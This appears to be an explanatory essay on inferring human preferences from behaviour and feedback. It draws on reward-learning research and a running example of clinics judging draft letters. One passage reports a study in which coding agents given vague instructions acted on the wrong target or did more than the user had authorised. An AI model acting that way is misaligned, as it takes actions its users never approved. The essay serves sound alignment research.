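Interpreting feedback also requires normative assumptions, because giving feedback is behaviour and Theorem 1 applies to all behaviour. When a doctor rejects a cold draft, the natural conclusion that she wants a warmer one depends on an assumption about how her responses relate to her preferences. A doctor who liked cold letters and always rejected what she liked would also reject the cold draft.

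A standard model of choices between two drafts shows where the assumption enters. If the gentle draft is better than the blunt one by an amount d, the doctor chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where β describes how reliably she chooses what she values. Suppose she picks the gentle draft 88% of the time. Then βd is about 2. If β is 1, the gentle draft is better by 2 points. If β is −1, it is worse by 2 points, and the data are exactly the same. Researchers take β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people choose the better option more often than the worse one.

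This assumption is much safer than any theory of why the archive is blunt. Writing a gentle letter took the tired doctors time, but choosing between two finished drafts takes the same effort whichever they prefer. Feedback still requires normative assumptions, but a well-designed question can rely on less controversial ones.

Even sensible assumptions will be partly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that every method of inferring rewards from behaviour needs a model of how the two are related, and that a fully accurate model would answer many of the main questions of psychology. Most methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although behavioural research suggests that they do not. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a faulty model of behaviour led to large errors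 in the inferred reward and improving the model reduced those errors.

The choice of assumption also affects how much an observer can learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still finding out what she likes and an observer who tries to infer her preferences from her actions, without seeing her rewards. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero, he can learn what the best action is by copying her latest one, but no method can guarantee that he learns the values of the other actions. If he assumes instead that her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth and that she chooses according to a formula like the one above, he can recover the rewards once he has fixed their total.

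Under the weaker assumption, if a new doctor tries various tones and settles on gentle letters, we would learn that gentleness suits her best, but not how much accuracy or brevity she would give up for it.

### When several reward functions fit

Several reward functions may fit an observer's data even if the observer has the right model of behaviour and unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call the reward function *partially identifiable* in this case, and work out exactly what remains undetermined with various kinds of data.

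Let D(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce, and B(R) the behaviour that would be best for her. The ambiguity is harmless if B(R₁) = B(R₂) whenever D(R₁) = D(R₂), because an observer then does not need to tell the two reward functions apart. The two clinics fail this condition because they produce the same data but want different letters. Skalse and colleagues also prove, as a counterpart of the data-processing inequality, that anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

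Often the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward does not change which action is best. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are enough to work out the best behaviour, as long as the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same.

Comparisons made without any error reveal only the order of a person's preferences, not their strength. Suppose a doctor always ranks outcome A above B and B above C, and the clinic must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If A is worth 10 to her and C is worth 0, the gamble is worth 5 on average. B is the better choice if it is worth 6 to her, and the gamble is better if B is worth 4. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so the clinic cannot determine the better choice from the ranking alone.

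A doctor can reveal more about the options' values if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she chooses according to the formula above with a known β, choosing one option 88% of the time indicates a larger difference in value than choosing it 55% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, we could calculate the size of every difference from her error rates. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

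Harmless ambiguity can become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose half the patients who receive a letter ring the clinic that day, and the doctors could have any of three reward functions. The first gives 10 points if the patient rings and 0 if she doesn't. The second, which might suit a clinic with overloaded telephone lines, gives 0 if she rings and 10 if she doesn't. The third gives 5 either way. A letter is worth 5 points on average under all three. If telephoning the patient instead is always worth 6, the doctors should telephone in every case, and an observer cannot tell from this which reward function they have.

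Suppose a new booking system raises the proportion of patients who ring to 90%. A letter is now worth 9 points under the first reward function, 1 under the second and 5 under the third. The doctors should switch to letters under the first and keep telephoning under the other two, but their earlier behaviour does not show which they should do.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if people's behaviour depends only on the average value of each action, a reward function that fits that behaviour perfectly can assign any value at all to an action once the probabilities of its outcomes change. Their proof requires rewards that depend on what happens after an action, as they do here. The clinic could resolve the ambiguity by showing its doctors two completed cases, one in which the patient rang and one in which she didn't, and asking which they prefer.

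## How far prior knowledge can replace feedback

The two clinics with identical inputs were an extreme case. A real model may already have enough information to write good letters without comments on its drafts, in which case the doctors are spending time on feedback it could have inferred.

### Evidence in the state of the world

People have usually lived and worked in a place for some time before a machine arrives. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) treat the condition of the place as evidence of what those people want. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still standing in the middle of a room Alice has been walking through. If she did not care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can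 infer that she does.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances Alice has had to break the vase. Suppose a careless person has a 50% chance of breaking it each time she walks across the room, and a careful person has a 1% chance. After one walk, the vase is about twice as likely to be unbroken if Alice is careful than if she is careless. After ten walks, it is more than 900 times as likely.

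Shah and colleagues' algorithm makes this comparison for many possible preferences at once. It represents Alice's preferences as a list of weights θ on features of the world, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that she tends to choose actions that score well on those weights. For each θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories h that end in the state s₀ that the robot sees:

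p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(h | θ).

It then looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely and adds the resulting reward function to the one Alice specified.

The researchers tested this in five small simulated worlds. In one, Alice gives no instructions, but the robot finds apple trees and a basket with two apples in it, infers that she was harvesting, and continues the harvest. In another, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery. When the specified reward did not mention the train, robots that simply avoided changing things let it stop. The robot that used the new algorithm detected that the train was running and that one battery was gone, and delivered another. It had also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because that preference would have left the world in nearly the same state as wanting the train to run.

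The method failed when the vase stood in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to cross. A careless person would have left that vase intact too, so the robot learned nothing from the intact vase and broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. The method also cannot detect preferences for conditions that people did not create. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

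In these experiments the robot had an exact model of how its world worked, and the researchers had chosen the features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used a learned model and learned features instead. It reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state, which is a much simpler task than inferring a clinic's attitude to its patients.

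The clinic's closest equivalent to the vase is its file of past letters. If the doctors have sent hundreds of cancer letters and none gives the diagnosis in its opening sentence, they have probably been avoiding it. But if the clinic has never sent anyone the result of a genetic test, the file provides no evidence about what tone such a letter should take, just as the vase in the corner provided none about Alice.

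### What language models supply unprompted

A language model also brings knowledge from its training. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an omitted specification this knowledge can fill in. For *What Prompts Don't Say*, they compiled 60 requirements, twenty for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. One requirement was that travel advice should mention visa rules. Each main prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and automated checkers tested the outputs against all twenty. A human annotator agreed with the checkers' verdicts 95.6% of the time.

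The researchers counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if more than 98% of its outputs met it. By that standard, the three models they tested guessed 41.1% of the time. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt guessed correctly.

The 41.1% depends heavily on how the researchers compiled their list of requirements, so it is not a general estimate of how often models can infer what people want. The researchers took some requirements from developers' published prompts, had the language model GPT-4o brainstorm others, and derived the rest from smaller models' mistakes. The tested models guessed 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts, but only 21.5% of those derived from mistakes, which were on the list because models tended to miss them.

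The finding about stability matters more to someone who has to rely on the guesses. How well a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. Performance on unstated requirements was also almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% after a model update. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce product descriptions that were easy to skim. A clinic that liked the tone of its letters in May could get colder ones in August without having changed anything.

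Models meet requirements less often when the prompt states many of them. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated nineteen, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B, a smaller model, 79.7%. A clinic therefore does better to state only the requirements its model tends to miss.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, but newer tests also find large gaps. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 simple-looking requests with unstated constraints, for example about privacy or a user's disability. The best model handled 48.3% of the scenarios correctly, even though the models could have discovered the constraints by exploring their surroundings. However, a language model simulated those surroundings and may have introduced some errors.

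The software around a model also affects how well it handles an incomplete request. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and found that the same change of harness could help one model and hurt another.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found a more encouraging result in tests of agents that search for sources and write research reports. Leaving the scope out of a request substantially lowered report quality, but leaving out the user's preferences usually lowered it less, and the drop was often not statistically significant. The agents may have guessed the preferences well, but the scores measured how much of a list of expected content each report covered, and a report can cover all of it in a way its reader dislikes.

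### Knowing a value and acting on it

A well-known dispute about language models concerns what their knowledge of values can be used for. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had made specifying values look easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a story about a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The man wishes for her to be further from the building's centre, without specifying that he wants her alive and unhurt, and the wish-granting machinery throws her out of the building.

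Barnett argued that people can use GPT-4 to judge whether an outcome they describe is good, and he thought its answers were approaching the reliability of an average person's. Developers would then have something close to a written-out function for human values, which he believed MIRI had thought hard to obtain. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected machines to be unable to understand them.

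Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into the machine's preferences, so that they determine what it tries to bring about. Their complexity makes this harder because there is more to get right. Barnett answered that developers could now point the machine at the function, which is a much simpler target than the whole of human value.

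Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubted that such a function would be good enough to use as a system's goal. He argued that a model might answer moral questions as well as a person does without having identified anything that a far more powerful system could safely maximise. This is again the concern about overoptimisation, that a judge whose errors are harmless in conversation may fail badly when a system searches for the outcomes the judge rates most highly.

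Part of the disagreement may be about what "human values" means. Another participant in the discussion suggested that Barnett used the term for what people say when asked, while MIRI used it for what people would conclude after long and idealised reflection.

Barnett seems right that models can now say a lot about what people value, and that this is useful. Yudkowsky is right that a model will not necessarily act on what it can say. Yang and colleagues' results contain a mild example. GPT-4o had suggested many of the brainstormed requirements when asked how each task could go wrong, yet the tested models, including GPT-4o, guessed only 40.0% of those requirements when the prompt did not state them. This is weak evidence about what a powerful system ultimately pursues, which is Yudkowsky's worry, since a model may omit visas simply because nothing in the request brought them up.

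Even if Barnett were right about everything, the two clinics would have a problem, because a function that perfectly reproduced an average person's judgement would recommend the same tone to both.

### Letting a model give the feedback

Developers can use a model's knowledge of values by having it judge outputs. Ordinarily they collect people's feedback, train a *reward model* on it to predict how good people would find an output, and train the system to produce outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model gives the feedback instead of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as using the probability that a model prefers one output to another in place of the probability that a person does.

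Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known version. Developers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise outputs. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that an evaluator then compares pairs of responses by the criteria it is given, such as which response is less harmful. The evaluator's choices become the training data for the reward model.

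An evaluator with the same inputs as the model that wrote the letters cannot add information about what this clinic wants, by the data-processing inequality. An evaluator trained on different text, or shown the clinic's complaints log, might add some, but only because its inputs are different. The principles do add information because people chose them, but choosing them extended the specification.

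AI feedback can still improve the letters a great deal. A model may recognise unkind sentences whenever it is asked to look for them but still write them, because it does not check for them as it writes. When developers train it on an evaluator's verdicts, it learns to use this ability while writing. The same training could teach models to mention visas.

AI feedback has done well in direct comparisons with human feedback. In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that human evaluators had no statistically significant preference between systems trained on AI feedback and those trained on human feedback for summaries and helpful dialogue. The evaluators rated the systems trained on AI feedback higher for harmlessness. Other researchers found that AI feedback sometimes made answers less harmful but also less correct, and suggested combining it with human feedback.

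Those results concern qualities that most people roughly agree on. Nearly everyone wants a summary to be faithful and a chatbot not to be abusive, so a model trained on a wide range of text should judge these well. An average rating across many evaluators is weak evidence of whether the AI labels would suit a particular clinic, especially one with unusual preferences.

Researchers often describe human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. Collecting more labels reduces noise but does not remove bias. Suppose a clinic wants blunt letters, and each doctor, judging in a hurry, has a 60% chance of favouring the blunt draft. If 101 doctors judge independently, the majority will favour it about 98% of the time. An AI evaluator that always favours the gentle draft will be wrong no matter how many verdicts it gives.

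For this reason, some recent work combines many cheap AI labels with a few careful human ones and tries to prove when the combination recovers what people prefer. The human labels are meant to correct the bias, so they must come from the people whose preferences are in question. This is especially important when outputs involve trade-offs. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) points out that annotators may each prefer a different balance between objectives, which makes their combined labels inconsistent. An AI evaluator's prior knowledge can cover the importance of accuracy, brevity and gentleness without covering how much brevity this clinic would give up for gentleness.

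### Caution when the value is unknown

A system that cannot infer a missing value may still be able to avoid situations where that value would matter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so she does not think about lava. The robot then drives into lava because nothing in its reward function penalises doing so.

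"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that a robot should treat the reward function its engineer wrote as evidence about what she wants in the places she had in mind. If those places contain no lava, a reward function that penalises lava produces the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The lack of a penalty is therefore almost no evidence about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

Formally, let w* be the weights that describe what the engineer wants and w̃ the ones she writes down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

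P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward from following w̃ in the training environment),

where β represents how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. The robot ends up fairly certain about grass, which affected its behaviour in training, and uncertain about lava, which did not.

Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. For example, a robot might be able to reach its target in four steps by crossing one square of lava, or in eight steps by going round, losing 1 point per step. As far as it knows, the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The lava is worth 0 on average, so the short route scores −4 on average and the long route scores −8. A robot that maximises its average score therefore crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare the worst cases instead. The short route could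 score as low as −14, while the long route still scores −8, so the robot goes round.

This worked well in their simulations when the robot had a separate sensor reading for each kind of ground. It also worked when the robot had not been given a way to identify lava and saw only 50 numbers for each square. It worked much less well when the robot first passed those numbers through a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, which made it hard for the robot to treat the lava with caution.

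The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold, the robot would still go round it, because the calculation would be the same. The definition of "worst case" is partly arbitrary, because it depends on which outcome counts as zero. That choice made a substantial difference in the researchers' tests.

The clinic poses a further difficulty because its letters have no equivalent of going round. If the manager was thinking of routine blood tests when she wrote her instruction, her silence about tone might mean little for a cancer letter, and a cautious model would allow for that. But every letter has some tone, and given the information the model has, either tone may be wrong. The model can compromise between them, or hold the letter back and ask.

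Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential, and the answers to those questions are themselves feedback. To ask at the right time, though, a model has to detect that the instruction has left something open. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes missing details from ambiguity. An ambiguous request contains its competing meanings, whereas a request with a missing detail may look complete, and a model can fill in the detail with an assumption and answer confidently without asking.

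One possible test of whether an instruction leaves something open is to generate several answers and check whether they differ. If the model writes some gentle letters and some blunt ones, that suggests the instruction does not settle the tone. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) shows how often this test would fail for programming tasks. Models' programs varied more on average when a task description left something out. But for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically. The model had settled on one interpretation, so comparing its programs would not reveal that there were others.

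Wrong guesses matter more when an agent can act on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent setups on 69 families of tasks in running computer systems and found that vague instructions systematically led them to act on the wrong target or do more than the user had authorised.

### Which values are left for feedback

Prior knowledge works best for values that are common and often written about. Yang and colleagues' models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, compared with 32.0% of those about style. The researchers suggest that format conventions are close to universal, so developers have already trained models to follow them. Gentleness towards a cancer patient is a matter of style, but people often discuss it in medical writing, so a model may well do better with it than the average for style implies.

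The models guessed 53.2% of the requirements that applied to every output, but only 22.9% of those that applied under some condition. The right degree of gentleness is also conditional, because it varies from letter to letter.

Unfortunately, people are also slow to discover such requirements by reading outputs. If a requirement is relevant to a fraction r of outputs, the model violates it in a fraction v of those, and a reader notices a violation with probability n, then the number of outputs she must read to have a 95% chance of finding it is

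N = log(0.05) / log(1 − r × v × n).

N is 29 if a requirement is relevant to a fifth of the letters, the model violates it in half of those letters, and the doctor notices every violation.

A model's guesses can leave out a minority's values even when people have written about those values. For example, a model that cannot tell clinics apart does best on average by writing what most clinics want, so all of its mistakes affect the clinics that want something else. A developer who looked only at the average would see no reason to change the model.

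Local values depend on facts that may not appear in the training text. For example, many of a clinic's patients may have a neighbour read their post to them, so the doctors want to keep diagnoses out of letters. A model could easily respect that wish once it knew about it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that the loss from incomplete prompts "can hardly be reduced without user knowledge". When users followed guidelines about what to include, performance rose by 15% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark.

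Prior knowledge drawn from what people have written cannot include values they have not yet formed. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested agents on several kinds of incomplete request, including some in which the user forms a preference only during the conversation, so the agent could not have looked it up beforehand. Agents consistently had the most trouble with these preferences and with ones that were impossible to satisfy. The users were language models, so the result is more about how agents respond to a new preference than about how people form one.

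## How a judgement of outputs carries information

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody could demonstrate the movement with a body like that, and it was unclear how to write a reward function for it, but anyone can recognise a backflip. They designed their method for tasks like this, where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it.

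The robot at first moved more or less at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A reward model learned to predict her answers, and the robot practised whatever the reward model scored highly. The person then compared clips of the improved robot, and the cycle repeated. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another.

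The judges in this case were the researchers themselves, who knew they wanted a backflip and could name it but had no formula for it. A clinic that has forgotten about gentleness is a harder case, because it is not aware of the value it left out.

The judges supplied very little information. For each pair of clips, a judge could answer that the first was better, that the second was better, that they were equally good, or that she could not compare them. One of four answers carries at most two bits, so 900 answers carry at most 225 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. This was enough because the clips supplied the detail, so the judges could pick out the movements that came closer to a backflip without having to describe one.

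### From a choice to a belief

To work out what the judges wanted from their choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The left side is the probability that a person prefers output A to output B. The reward r(A) measures how good the person finds A, and r(B) measures the same for B. The exponential function turns both rewards into positive numbers, and the probability of choosing A is A's share of their total.

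Only the difference between the rewards matters, so this is the earlier formula for a doctor choosing between two drafts, with her reliability β set to 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins.

Nobody observes r directly, so the system fits the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice r is a neural network that calculates a score from the output, so a judgement of one letter also changes the scores of similar letters.

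In the earlier example of two clinics with identical inputs, suppose the model drafts two letters about the same test result that differ only in gentleness, by one point on some scale. Clinics that want gentle letters value each point of gentleness at +2, and clinics that want blunt ones value it at −2. A doctor at a blunt clinic picks the blunter letter 88% of the time, and a doctor at a gentle clinic picks it 12% of the time. The ratio is e², or about 7.4, so by Bayes' rule, each choice of the blunter letter multiplies the odds that the clinic wants blunt letters by 7.4.

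Before any doctor chose a letter, the model assigned a 30% probability to the clinic being blunt. One choice of the blunter letter raised this to 76%, and a second raised it to 96%. If the first doctor had chosen the gentler letter, the probability would have fallen to about 5%. A single comparison reduces the model's initial 0.88 bits of uncertainty about this clinic by 0.40 bits on average, while thinking for longer could not reduce it.

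This calculation assumes that the model can detect how gentle each letter is, and that the letters differ in no other way. If the blunter letter is also shorter, the doctor may have chosen it for its length.

It also assumes that mistakes are rarer the further apart the letters are. But people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. With that allowance, the probability the model assigns to a blunt clinic would rise to 70% after one choice and 92% after two. No single choice could multiply the odds by more than 19, which limits the effect of one slip.

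### The drafts have to differ

If both letters are equally gentle, doctors at the two kinds of clinic are equally likely to pick either one. The ratio is then e⁰, which is 1, and the model's belief stays at 30% no matter how many verdicts it receives. Feedback can reveal a preference about gentleness only if the people giving it see outputs that differ in gentleness.

Comparisons between letters that differ only slightly carry little information. If the letters are a tenth of a point apart, a doctor at a blunt clinic picks the blunter one only 55% of the time, and each such choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A single choice is a tenth as strong as evidence as it is when the letters are a full point apart, and most of the choices cancel each other out. It therefore takes about 76 of these comparisons to shift the log odds as far, on average, as one full-point comparison.

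A pair is informative about a value only if people who disagree about that value would choose differently, so a large difference in gentleness can be useless too if the letters also differ in something more important. Suppose the gentle letter is accurate, the blunt one gives the wrong diagnosis, and every clinic values the accuracy at 10 points. Doctors at both kinds of clinic will pick the gentle letter more than 99.9% of the time, so that choice raises the model's probability that this clinic wants gentleness only from 70% to 70.01%.

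Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give evidence of this from an experiment with monetary lotteries. They asked 267 people in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to predict each person's choices in 13 new pairs. The model was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, and 68% of the time when it saw two of the person's choices from easy pairs, such as those where one lottery was plainly better. With two choices from harder pairs, on which people disagree more, it was right 71% of the time, the same as when it saw the person's own written description of their preferences.

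The judge also has to be able to see the difference. The usual reward functions for some of the simulated robots penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Nobody can see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from the reward functions they compared their method against. Similarly, a doctor comparing two letters cannot see which one would get the patient to ring.

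### Measurable and expressed preferences

Developers can check whether their feedback data meet the condition. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying which preferences a dataset of comparisons could reveal and which it does reveal. A *measurable preference* is a dimension on which the two responses in a pair differ, so that choosing between them could reveal a preference. An *expressed preference* is a dimension that predicts which response people chose. In the paper's example, if the two responses in every pair are either both secular or both traditional, the data cannot show which kind people prefer, however many people answer.

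The method has three steps. First, the researchers convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This neural network learns to reconstruct each difference from a few recurring components. They allow 32 components for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.

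The second step names the components. The researchers show a language model five pairs in which a component is strong, and ask what distinguishes the responses. The answer might be that one of them uses emojis. To test the name, the researchers have another model choose which response fits it better in up to 300 further pairs. They keep the name only if these choices correlate with the component's actual values.

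In the third step they estimate how much each component changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. Only this step uses people's choices, so a developer could run the first two on a set of drafts, find that none differ in gentleness, and produce better drafts before paying anyone to compare them.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven widely used datasets. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. They used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well the components predicted people's choices. The components averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, whose scores come without reasons. On average, the components achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That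 is a lot for about four components per pair, but a clinic could not assume that the value missing from its specification was among the named components.

The researchers also compared the components with the reasons people had written for 5,000 of their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four components active in that pair, and that 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive components picked at random. So much of the matching is coincidence, though clearly not all of it. People may also be wrong about why they chose as they did.

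Some of the expressed preferences were familiar, such as preferring structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most appeared in only one dataset, and some conflicted. For example, flippant jokes make a response more likely to win among users of Reddit and LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants.

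An expressed preference is only a correlation, and it can mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is not the obvious explanation, since three quarters of the people judging the responses described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also points out that some people answer without having any preference, so an expressed preference may not reflect a value at all.

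Averages also hide disagreement. People in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% had the opposite preference. Giving each person a separate weight for this dimension, learned from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices slightly, by up to 1.1%. The improvement came faster when the researchers learned from conversations whose responses differed most on that dimension, as the calculation about small differences would suggest.

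### How the drafts are made

Community Alignment and an earlier dataset, PRISM, can measure quite different preferences, even though contributors to both were told to start conversations that touched on values. In PRISM, responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. For instance, one response to a question about abortion gives substantive information and the other declines to answer. In Community Alignment, responses differ in what they recommend or prioritise. One might suggest practical steps and another a change of attitude, or one might be optimistic and another critical.

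Movva and colleagues attribute this to how each dataset's developers generated the responses. PRISM's developers drew them independently from 21 language models, while Community Alignment's developers asked a single model for a set of responses that represented diverse values. If they are right, how the developers generated the responses determined much of what could be learned from people's choices among them.

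*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) explains why using 21 different models was not the better way to get variety. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their answers with the models' behaviour on two dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified these dimensions as the main ways in which values vary around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to values that emphasise individual self-expression.

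Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The four included one from each end of a dimension and one in between. People's choices varied widely within every country. When the models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

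The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers selected responses for the participants that spanned each dimension, whereas the models wrote their default responses. But developers usually collect feedback on default responses too, by letting a model write several and asking people to choose. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four responses contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one expressing survival values.

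Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every draft reply is secular, religious users' choices show which one they dislike least.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help, because it changes the wording without necessarily changing the values. Telling a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" worked much better. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither kind of value.

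The researchers then tested whether the extra variety made values easier to learn. They generated new responses to PRISM's requests, either independently or as a deliberately diverse set. A language model stood in for the people and always chose the response closer to one particular value. Models fine-tuned on the independent responses expressed that value better than their original versions only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the diverse responses did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models, worked no better than fine-tuning on independent responses from one model. Real people would choose less consistently than the language model did, so the experiment shows what could be learned from the responses, but not how well feedback from a real population would work.

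These results also suggest that a model's prior knowledge can help it choose which drafts to offer for feedback, rather than replace the feedback. A model that has learned that tone matters can write one gentle draft and one blunt one, and a doctor's choice shows which this clinic wants. This fails for a dimension that the model does not vary. For example, at the clinic whose patients have a neighbour read their post to them, if both drafts name the diagnosis, the doctor cannot object to that by choosing between them.

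### What each form of feedback can express

She could object by crossing out the diagnosis. Pairwise comparison is the standard way to train language models on human feedback, but *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls it very limited. The paper surveys 141 others and finds that people also teach machines in many other ways, including demonstrations, corrections and facial expressions.

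Jeon and colleagues had earlier proposed treating every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The forms differ in how many options there are and who determines them. In a comparison, the options are the two letters the model offers. When a doctor edits a letter, her options are all the letters she could write. For the clinic, the main forms compare as follows.

| Form | What the doctor does | What it can express | What it leaves open |
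|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks one of two drafts | Which draft is better | Why, and whether either is good enough |
| Rating | Gives a draft 2 out of 5 | That a draft is poor, even if the other is worse | Why, and whether a colleague's 2 means the same |
| Edit | Rewrites the draft | A preference for a letter the model never offered | Which of her changes mattered |
| Correction | Says what to change in this letter | Where the fault is and how to fix it | Whether other letters need the same change |
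| Comment | Gives a reason or a general rule | When a value applies, and why | How much it is worth against other values |

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, although a rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits of information and a choice between two drafts at most one. When the researchers replaced the human judge with perfectly accurate scores, their simulated robots still learned much better from comparisons, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. In Atari games, where the researchers had limited the scores' range, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

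Editing doesn't require drafts that already differ, because the doctor creates the difference herself. If she removes the diagnosis, the system has a pair of letters, before and after, and a record of which she prefers. Editing takes effort, though, so she will probably stop once the letter is good enough. If she sends a draft unchanged, she may like it or may just be busy, which is the same ambiguity as in the archive of blunt letters.

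Comments can be the most concise form of feedback. Suppose the clinic sends ten kinds of letter and wants them all to be gentle except third reminders. If the model treated each kind separately, two comparisons for each would take 20 verdicts, while a doctor could state the rule in one sentence. She could also give the reason for it, which would help the model with a new kind of letter that nobody has judged.

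In practice, people seldom write such comments. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, and much of it was as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 chatbot users to find out why. Some struggled to put the problem into words. Others found that the chatbot lost track of the task, or that checking whether it had taken in their feedback was too much work. Many simply asked again, started a new conversation, or fixed the output by hand. Those manual fixes would be informative, but the system may never receive them.

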